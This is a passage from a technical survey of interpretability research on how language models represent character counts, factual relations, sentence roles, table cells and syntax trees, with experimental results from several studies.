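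They inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline reliably. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs reduced the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, including @@, >>, }} and ||, and most of these are common in code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

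The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter. A piece containing @@ could seem shorter than it was, but not if the part after @@ was longer than the whole alternative. This pattern would occur if the count restarted at @@. The researchers predicted the error from the behaviour of particular heads, so it is good evidence that those heads help the model count.

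### Ten latents or one curve

Ten crosscoder latents cover character counts up to 150. Each responds to a range of counts, so none represents exactly 42 characters, for example. On the "aluminum" prompt, one active latent covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Activations rebuilt from these ten latents alone closely reproduce the curve, with slight kinks at the latents' directions.

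Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. This is reassuring because a larger dictionary could in theory keep cutting a curve into smaller pieces, a problem that affects sparse autoencoders more generally. Some splitting did still occur, with three latents covering counts from about 20 to 45. One responded at every line width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

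Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but they needed the latents to find it. They had first tried probing and patching without latents and made little progress, because they were looking for a straight line, had not separated the current character count from the line width, and did not expect the width to appear only at newlines.

A boundary head is simpler to describe in terms of curves, as a single rotation, than in terms of latents, as a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents. The researchers call the extra difficulty of the latent description a "complexity tax". Avoiding it took a lot of work and was possible only because they could label every token with its true count. That would be much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

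### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes for the count at every layer. The table gives each model's best layer and the share of variance among that layer's average activations explained by three principal components.

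| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The stronger models have a smooth curve in the right order, but unlike Haiku's, it is clearest in later layers, never in the first two, and needs about three dimensions instead of six. The data could explain some of this difference. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, but here every line had the same maximum, so the count and the space remaining always added up to 150. A probe for the count could therefore have detected the space remaining, which in Haiku appears only after the boundary heads make their comparison.

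A model with a more readable character count does not always predict line breaks better. Pythia 160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M, but it predicted only 36% of the newlines correctly, while Pythia 410M predicted 64%. GPT-2 XL, which is much larger than either, predicted 20%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that newline accuracy depends more on how much wrapped text was in a model's training data than on the model's size.

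They also examined public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. In all three, the 20 latents that varied most with position peaked at character counts spread over almost the whole line. One Llama latent is most active near character 62. The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but missed their role in counting. A language model writes such labels after reading passages on which a latent is active, and those passages may have little in common except their position in the line. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with Haiku, whose latents looked like dozens of vague "newline" features until the team plotted their activity against the true count.

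### Does Llama use the curve?

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* provides causal evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top three components at layer 5 raised the average line-break error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Removing a helix defined with three linear probes also had little effect at widths up to 150, so the model's count evidently does not depend on those three probe directions alone.

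Unlike the circles that models use for digits, the helix does not seem to be periodic. Both this study and Sinii and Balagansky's found that it makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the maximum line length in their data. A period of 155 would put counts of 10 and 165 at the same angle. But when the researchers extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 69% to 18%. The single turn therefore seems to reflect the range of counts they measured.

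They also trained the model to match an ideal helix at layer 5, without showing it the correct line breaks. The average error on widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the right answers. But training the model to match only the plain count, along a single direction, reduced the error to 7.9, so most of the benefit came from a clearer count rather than the helical shape. Copying only the improved helix into the original model barely reduced the error, to 12.9.

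### Counting down in a larger Llama model

Rotation against a target length also appears in tasks other than line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. For targets below 11 words, the model almost always got the length right. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, one begins to respond around the middle, and one peaks at the end, much like the overlapping ranges of Haiku's boundary heads.

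The same heads work when the prompt does not state a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length between backticks, followed by a third. The model stores the length of each finished string at its closing backtick. The strings in the prompt had 30 to 50 characters, but when the researchers replaced the activations at the closing backticks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the new length.

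The heads' keys for the target length and queries for the current position lie on two similar curves. In two of the three heads, the keys and queries match most closely when position and target are equal, and their similarities show the same ringing as in Haiku. This is the best evidence so far that another company's model uses the same geometry, although two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

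Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text and chat logs for places where the output of layer 18's attention resembled its output near the end of a sentence. They found matches near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on most of them, so the examples suggest where the model may count down but not how often it relies on these heads.

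## Facts as relations between a subject and an object

Researchers write a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" as a triple, (Paris, capital of, France), made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The model needs a way to get from the subject to the object, because a relation has no scale like that of numbers or dates. A single linear map does this almost as well as a transformer's many layers for some relations but fails almost completely for others, and researchers disagree about why.

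### From France to Paris with one matrix

Either item can serve as the subject, and most experiments start from France and ask for Paris. In the prompt "The capital of France is", let s be the residual stream at "France" in an early or middle layer. Let o be the residual stream at the last token after the final layer, which determines the next word. The layers in between compute a complicated function, o = F(s). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace it with

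o ≈ βWs + b

They obtained W from the model's own derivatives. The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of o for a small change in each coordinate of s. Near one subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

much as a tangent approximates a curve near one point. Hernandez and colleagues calculated J for eight subjects, with the other seven facts as examples in each prompt. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(s₀) − Js₀. Between real subjects, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted in the four relations they checked, so they added the factor β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

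They scored the map in two ways, using only facts that the model itself got right. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, not the trumpet, they took o′ from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and changed the activation at "Miles Davis" to

s_new = s + W†(o′ − o)

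W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because an exact inverse would amplify noise. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top answer. The table gives GPT-J results for 11 of the 47 relations.

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
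| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Across all relations, faithfulness averaged 59% and causality 81%. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest causality for each relation, so these figures are favourable. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of its answers. They suggest that there are too many names of people and companies for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

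The map can also find facts that the model does not output. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again, GPT-J usually repeated "Oslo". Its top answer on such prompts was correct 2% of the time, while the map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time.

### Why a dictionary has no entry for a relation

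If every capital lay at the same displacement from its country, a single direction could represent "capital of", and o would equal s + b. Word arithmetic relies on this idea when it computes Paris − France + Spain and gets a vector close to Madrid. In GPT-J, adding a fixed vector reproduced the model's answers much less well than the full map did. The map needs W, which has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. A dictionary of directions can contain entries for France and Paris, but no single entry can represent the rule that takes France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, because that rule is an operation on vectors.

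Fixing the object does give a direction. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that ran the map for "city in country" backwards from France, Germany and Italy. This produced three directions that could be used to classify cities by country. A dictionary could include a direction for every country, but it would not show that these directions all belong to one relation.

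The relative importance of W and b varies. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested GPT-J on pairs of related words. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, Ws alone matched 90% of the model's answers, compared with 95% for the full map. For other relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. In Llama 7B, they tested the relation between things and their colours in several languages. Ws alone scored 19%, s + b 45%, and the full map 70%.

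A map could score well on word forms by copying the stem, because many related forms begin with the same token. Xia and Kalita checked for this in GPT-J and found that the map ranked the correct full forms above bare stems. They did not test causality, so it is less certain that the model depends on these maps.

### Forty-seven matrices in one tensor

Storing a separate matrix for each of the 47 relations takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with one third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices, for the subject, relation and object. Combining it with a vector r for one relation gives that relation's matrix:

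W_r[o, s] = Σₖ T[s, k, o] r[k]

To keep the tensor small, they first projected the subject, relation and object vectors into fewer dimensions. With 50, 30 and 50 dimensions, which were among the sizes they tried, the three projections and the core tensor contain about 607,000 numbers. Networks with fewer than a million numbers gave more correct answers than simplified matrices trained separately for each relation.

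This compression works less well for subjects outside the training data. For those subjects, the network matched or beat always giving the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. On an extended set of 79 relations, it got 42% right on average, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the matrices share. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree subject and a character trait were nearly interchangeable, with scores of around 65%. Maps involving countries formed another group, as did maps involving opposites. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than a specific relation. The gender scores alone are weak support because there are only two possible answers, but the grouping also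 appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B. Some of the grouping comes from spelling. The map for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "fast" and "fastest" begin with the same letter.

A tensor that captured a general system of relations should also produce matrices for new relations. Except in arithmetic, this one did so only for relations so similar to those in training that their maps were already interchangeable. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", the network averaged 96% on arithmetic relations that were not in its training data. With random relation vectors, it could still memorise the training facts but performed far worse on new ones, so it relies on regularities in how the language model represents the operations.

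### A theory of facts inside the subject's vector

If a linear map can extract "Paris" from the vector for France, the vector must already contain that fact. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, developed a theory in which a subject's vector is a sum of its attributes:

s = A₁a₁ + A₂a₂ + … + A_R a_R

For France, a₁ might be the vector for Paris and a₂ the vector for the euro. Each matrix A places its attribute in a separate part of the space, so one linear map per relation can recover it. The MLP only has to select the part that answers the question.

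A one-layer transformer can provably store all the facts about N subjects and R relations using a number of dimensions proportional to R log N. Going from a thousand subjects to a million therefore only doubles the dimensions. In the rival account, subjects have unstructured vectors and the weights act as a look-up table, which must grow in proportion to the number of facts. The total storage is similar in both accounts, because the first stores the facts in the subjects' vectors instead of the weights.

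Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random facts each. With learned subject vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for all 16 relations, while fixed random vectors needed 512. Linear maps recovered nearly every fact from the learned vectors but did no better than chance on the fixed ones. The researchers then froze a trained network, invented new random facts, and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which is good evidence that its MLP had learned to select attributes rather than memorise individual facts.

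The theory also predicts how a network fails when its vectors are too small. With 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, like answering "the euro" when asked for France's capital. If the errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind.

The evidence from pretrained models is correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to predict the output vector for an answer's first token from the subject's activation. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of new subjects in the three models tested on these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, which suggests that earlier layers assemble the subject's attributes. The researchers did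 not test whether the models used the information that the probes found.

### Competing explanations for the failures

When a map fails, the model may still use a linear code, because a Jacobian averaged over a few examples can miss it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained probes on thousands of sentences to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from its activation for the sentence alone. The probes' predictions matched the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B more than 90% of the time on a sentence's tense and on whether it was true. The Jacobian method came close to the probes only on truth. The comparison is imperfect, because the methods used different prompts and very different amounts of data. The results also varied between models, with the probe for a sentence's language scoring 0.98 in Llama but 0.62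 in Gemma.

Another possible explanation is how often the subject and object appear together in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted these co-occurrences in the training data of the OLMo models. Across relations, the count correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality was usually above 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, or 4,000 times for OLMo 1B, whether this happened early or late in training. Stars and their constellations appeared together only 21 times on average, and causality was only 44%, even though OLMo 7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time. The study did not change the training data, so the cause might be some other difference between relations that accompanies frequency.

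In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) emphasise whether each subject has only one object. For each of 40 relations, they looked for a matrix that maps the joined vectors of related word pairs to zero and those of unrelated pairs to a vector of length at least 1. In three word-embedding and text-encoding models, the error was zero for relations between word forms, about 0.46 for encyclopedic relations, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for lexical relations such as part and whole.

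However, this test depends more on which words are paired than on what the models learned. Suppose M gives zero for India–Hindi, India–English and Britain–English. Because M is linear,

M(Britain, Hindi) = M(Britain, English) + M(India, Hindi) − M(India, English) = 0

so it must also accept Britain–Hindi, whatever vectors the words have. Conversely, with about a hundred one-to-one pairs and vectors of 300 or more coordinates, some matrix fits almost any vectors perfectly, including random ones. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured the error on the same pairs they used to fit M, so the zero for word forms says little about the models.

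### Predicting success without the relation

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) argues that linearity depends mainly on the subject's representation. For France, the researchers averaged the Jacobians for other countries, using neutral prompts of the form "France is known for". They applied this average to the difference between France's activation and those of the other countries to get a ranking of all tokens, which they call an entity lens. They checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, these ranks predicted the faithfulness of separately fitted relation maps with a rank correlation of 0.74.

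| Relation | Faithfulness | Median rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 100% | 17 |
| Country to capital | 88% | 7 |
| Country to currency | 40% | 31,000 |
| Person to sport | 95% | 17 |
| Person to position in sport | 61% | 4,400 |
| Person to university | 59% | 24,000 |
| Person to father | 7% | 5,100 |

The subject's type cannot explain these differences, because both countries and people have some relations that work well and others that work badly. The prediction also depends partly on the relation, because the score is based on where the lens ranks that relation's answer, although the lens itself uses no information about the relation. The result suggests that linear maps tend to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

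The correlation was weaker in six other models, at 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. Within a single relation, the lens also predicted poorly which facts the map would reproduce, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous names, such as the star "rho01 Cnc", for which the lens gave words about computer-controlled machining. Even so, if prominence were the main cause of linearity, the correlation across individual facts should be stronger.

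They also tested which part of the map identifies the relation, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals got 12 right, and it still named 12 capitals when they kept its b but took Ws from the map for largest cities. With the reverse swap, the map for largest cities got eight right, down from 12, and b alone got none. For this pair, b mostly determines which relation the map computes, while Ws supplies information about the country. Calling a relation a matrix is therefore more accurate for word forms, where Ws alone is nearly enough, than for capitals.

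### What the answer's first token hides

Most of these scores are based only on the first token of the answer, which can make a relation look more linear than it is. Rohweder and colleagues at first got 100% faithfulness for the years in which presidents were born and elected. OLMo 3's tokenizer puts the space before a year in a separate token, so the map's output matched the model's only on that space. After correction, the scores were 74% and 79%. Without the correction to these two relations, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map could match it without identifying the institution.

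The number of possible answers also matters. A map for gender has only two options, so it can succeed even if gender is not prominent in the subject's activation. A map for fathers has to identify a particular name among hundreds, each usually the answer for only one person. But when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the average number of subjects per answer, the lens's correlation with faithfulness rose slightly, to 0.76. The answer set therefore distorts the scores but does not explain most of the differences between relations.

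The linearity of a relation such as "capital of" thus depends on how strongly a particular model's activation for the subject already encodes the answer. The measured score also depends on the layer, the prompt and the set of answers. Mentioning a fact often in training may strengthen its encoding, but testing this would require training otherwise identical models on text in which the same facts appear more or less often.

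## Sentence roles, tables and trees

A model can learn during training that Paris is the capital of France, but it has to work out who chases whom from the input sentence. A sum of word vectors can't record this, because "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog" have the same total. The same problem affects 7 − 4 and 4 − 7, as well as table cells, where a number's meaning depends on its column.

### Multiplying words by roles

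The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed role-filler binding in 1990, under the name tensor product representation. It multiplies the vector f for each filler, such as a word, by the vector r for its role and adds up the products:

M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

For example, let dog be (1, 2), cat (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (1, 1). The table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

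| | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| M, first row | 4, 3 | 4, 1 |
| M, second row | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |
| M times (1, −1) | (1, 2), dog | (3, 1), cat |
| M times (0, 1) | (3, 1), cat | (1, 2), dog |

These two role vectors are not perpendicular, so each role needs a separate unbinding vector to read out its filler. The subject's unbinding vector is (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The object's is (0, 1). Unbinding vectors exist whenever no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

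The residual stream is a list of numbers, not a grid. Researchers therefore write M as one long list, vec(M), and let a linear map place it in the model's coordinates:

h ≈ W vec(M) + b

### Fitting the formula to language models

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests this formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. It uses the final-layer activation at the full stop that ends each sentence. On sentences left out of the fit, the formula explained 71% of the variance in Qwen3 8B, 64% in OLMo 2 13B and 74% in GPT-OSS 20B. In three models designed to turn a sentence into a single vector, it explained 90% to 94%.

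These scores are weak evidence for multiplication. The fit gave each of the 82 words a vector with at least 128 coordinates, which is enough for W to map every pairing of a word and a role to any vector. The formula would therefore fit just as well if a model had unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" and simply added them up. In a patching experiment in the paper, changing the subject by adding a difference calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effect as copying the activation from another sentence, but we would also expect this if the model added up unrelated vectors.

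Success on new pairings of words and roles is better evidence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted the formula to sentences where a word such as "scientist" was never the subject. The formula still worked for sentences where "scientist" was the subject. If the vector for "scientist as subject" were unrelated to all others, they could not have derived it from other sentences.

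McCoy and colleagues also replaced the models' vectors with the formula's output, and the models' behaviour changed little. When they then moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read sentence roles (who did what to whom) almost perfectly from the full residual stream of three models, but not from the small part of it that translates directly into words.

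### What products cost a dictionary

Suppose a language has 10 roles and 1,000 fillers. A dictionary with one direction for each role-filler pair needs 10,000 entries, while a dictionary that lists roles and fillers separately needs 1,010. An eleventh role would add 1,000 entries to the first dictionary and one to the second.

A sparse autoencoder has the first kind of dictionary. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* derives its latents from the role-filler formula. The latent for "actor as subject" unbinds the subject and compares the result with the vector for "actor":

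z = ReLU(actorᵀ M u_subject)

Here u_subject is the unbinding vector for the subject. Given an approximate inverse of W, the calculation reduces to one dot product with h plus a constant, so an ordinary encoder can perform it.

The paper uses this recipe to build autoencoders without training them. These autoencoders reconstructed 98% to 99% of the variance in the three language models. In 95% to almost 100% of comparisons, a latent was more active on sentences that contained its pairing than on those that did not. Ordinary trained autoencoders did about as well. An autoencoder can therefore succeed on such sentences even if the model builds its code from products, but the autoencoder's list of latents won't show that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a component.

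The formula explained at most 74% of the variance in these models, and the autoencoder's reconstruction scores are not further evidence for it. The autoencoder does better partly because the strength of each latent can vary from sentence to sentence, while in the formula a word is either present or absent.

### Tags on separate tokens

The activation at the full stop has to describe the whole sentence in one vector. But a transformer also keeps a residual stream at every earlier token, which allows a simpler way to bind items. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, which the prompt leaves out, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand.

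They propose that the model adds matching tags to the two members of each pair:

h(Alice) ≈ Alice + p₁, h(France) ≈ France + c₁

h(Bob) ≈ Bob + p₂, h(Thailand) ≈ Thailand + c₂

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his. Addition is enough here only because the items are at separate tokens. If the model added all four activations together, swapping c₁ and c₂ would not change the total.

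Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags in LLaMA 30B by averaging over 500 samples, then used that difference to swap the tags. The table shows how often the model's answer still matched the original text.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
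| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, so the theory predicts the recovery in the last row. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

Tags from one task also work in others, though less well. In prompts with three people, the model scored 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from biographies, where chance is 33%. New combinations of the tag vectors also worked, unless two tags were so close together that the model confused them. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering format in which the model used a different method.

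### Finding an item in a long list

Those experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A short version of their experiment uses two prompts, each of which lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question about |
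|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Source | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the source run into the base run, at a layer where the model had identified the item but not yet retrieved it. The base run's new answer shows what information the activation contained. The model should answer "jam" if it contained a position ("second in the list"), "ale" if it contained the name "Ann", and "pie" if it contained a pointer to the word "pie".

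All three kinds of information affected the answer. For groups at the beginning and end of the list, position determined the answer almost by itself. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model located the position only roughly. The name and the pointer mattered more for these middle groups.

The pointer is necessary because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain any information about the later word "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first has to form a pointer to "Tim" at a later token, because it cannot search for a name marked with "tea".

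Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula that gives the item in group i the score

score(i) = bell curve around the position + bonus if i matches the name + bonus if i matches the pointer

The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with Gemma 2 2B's output probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

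This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt, who changed the token positions that the model received and found that the tags still worked. "Position" here means an item's rank in the list, which a tag could represent. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put long stretches of filler text between the groups, the positional signal became less precise and the signal from the name weakened. They suggest this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

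### What depends on several tokens at once

In sentences with a fixed template, the role-filler formula adds one term for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. It leaves out anything that depends on a combination of words, such as how likely a chef is to teach an astronaut. The test sentences differed only in those three words, so such combinations probably account for most of the variance that the formula did not explain in language models, which was 26% to 36%.

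Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, isolated this joint part in a different task. Their prompts state that a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and a date the model has to supply. With the three given months as A, B and C, the answer is C + (B − A), here July. Arora and colleagues ran all 1,728 combinations of months and split the activation at the last token into

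h = mean + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The term h_A is the average activation for a given first month A, minus the overall mean. The term h_AB is the average over all prompts with a given first month A and second month B, minus the overall mean, h_A and h_B, so it contains only what the combination adds. For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 when A and B are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Its average is zero for every value of A and for every value of B, so all of it is in h_AB.

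In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, h_AB is arranged by the interval B − A, which is not stated in the prompt. Removing h_AB harmed performance most around layers 15 to 17. In those layers, the model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers left only h_AB and the mean. From about layer 18, the model relied mainly on the term for all three months, which is arranged by the answer. Layer 18 is also where Feucht and colleagues found the neurons that add months. Keeping only the mean and the three-month term in later layers made the model more accurate than normal, possibly because the other terms interfere with the three-month term.

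The model also uses the arrangement. Changing the interval along the average vectors for B − A shifted the answer by the corresponding number of months, and vectors taken from questions about hours also worked for questions about months. The terms for the other two pairs of months were also neatly ordered by their differences, but removing them had little effect. A clear geometric pattern for two tokens can therefore arise without the model using it for the answer. Control experiments suggested that the tokens only need to occur together for such a pattern to arise.

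The split works for any activation, whether or not the model multiplies vectors, but it requires a prompt for every combination of inputs. Adding a fourth month would raise the number of prompts to 20,736.

### Tables

Each cell of a table belongs to both a row and a column. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines whether language models encode such pairs of indices when they read prose that contains table-like information. One of its texts states that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers labelled each city with two numbers, the order in which its person appears and the order of the relation. Berlin gets (2, 2) because Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation.

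In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, a few directions in a middle layer were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. The cities form a grid along the best two directions, with people on one axis and relations on the other. The method looks for directions that match the two numbers, so the grid alone is not very surprising, and the interventions are more informative. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation for a city across this plane, the model's score for that city was highest in its own cell and fell with distance from it. Shifting the relation index by one raised the score of the answer in the next column. Disturbing the activation along these directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect.

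This direct evidence about a stored code comes from prose, whereas the research on tables concerns attention and behaviour. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in 16 models on 2,000 questions about tables. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table, middle layers concentrate it on the cells relevant to the question, and in late layers those cells contribute more to the output.

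To check whether the models need this attention, Wang and colleagues blocked it in one quarter of the layers at a time in five models. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. Blocking the last quarter had little effect in models based on Llama, but accuracy fell sharply in Qwen models whichever quarter was blocked, so the division into phases is less clear for them. Attending to the correct cell is also not enough to answer correctly, since Llama 3.1 8B's middle layers had done so in about 47% of its wrong answers. These measurements show where the models get information from, but not how they encode rows and columns.

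In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested only the models' behaviour. They wrote tables of 256 cells either row by row, with the headers listed once at the top, or column by column, with each header directly before its values. The models had to find a value in one column and return the value from another column in the same row. The table shows accuracy with the column layout minus accuracy with the row layout, in percentage points.

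| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

The order in which a table's cells are listed affects whether a model picks the wrong row or the wrong column. When Qwen2.5 Coder was given the widest tables row by row, 69% of its answers came from the correct row but only 4% from the correct column. When it was given the tallest tables column by column, 77% came from the correct column and 7% from the correct row.

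The position of the headers matters as well as the direction of reading. In a separate test with many table shapes, the column layout scored 36% overall, but only 6% when all its headers were at the top. The row layout scored 34%. Ma and colleagues do not identify a mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models track position imprecisely, which would produce similar errors, because in a wide row the model must match, say, the 30th value with the 30th header. All three models are small, so larger ones may do better on the same tables.

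### Distances in a syntax tree

Sentences also have a tree structure, which a list of roles does not fully capture. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the cat chases the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" are linked to "chases", and each "the" to its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "cat" and "mouse" are two links apart.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for these distances in a model's activations. As *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the experimenter trains a matrix B so that

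‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Squaring the distances makes it possible to fit a tree. If "chases" is at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "mouse" at (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, which matches the number of links between them in the tree. This works for any tree if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. With ordinary distances, "cat" and "mouse" would have to be on opposite sides of the verb, which would leave no place for a third word linked to the verb.

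However, the tree for "the mouse chases the cat" has the same distances, so the structural probe cannot distinguish the two sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simon et al., 2024) therefore trains a polar probe, which uses angles as well as distances. The distance between two words indicates whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other indicates the type of link and which word depends on which. In the example, subjects could lie along the first axis and objects along the second. Swapping the nouns would then put "mouse" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), reversing their roles while keeping every distance the same.

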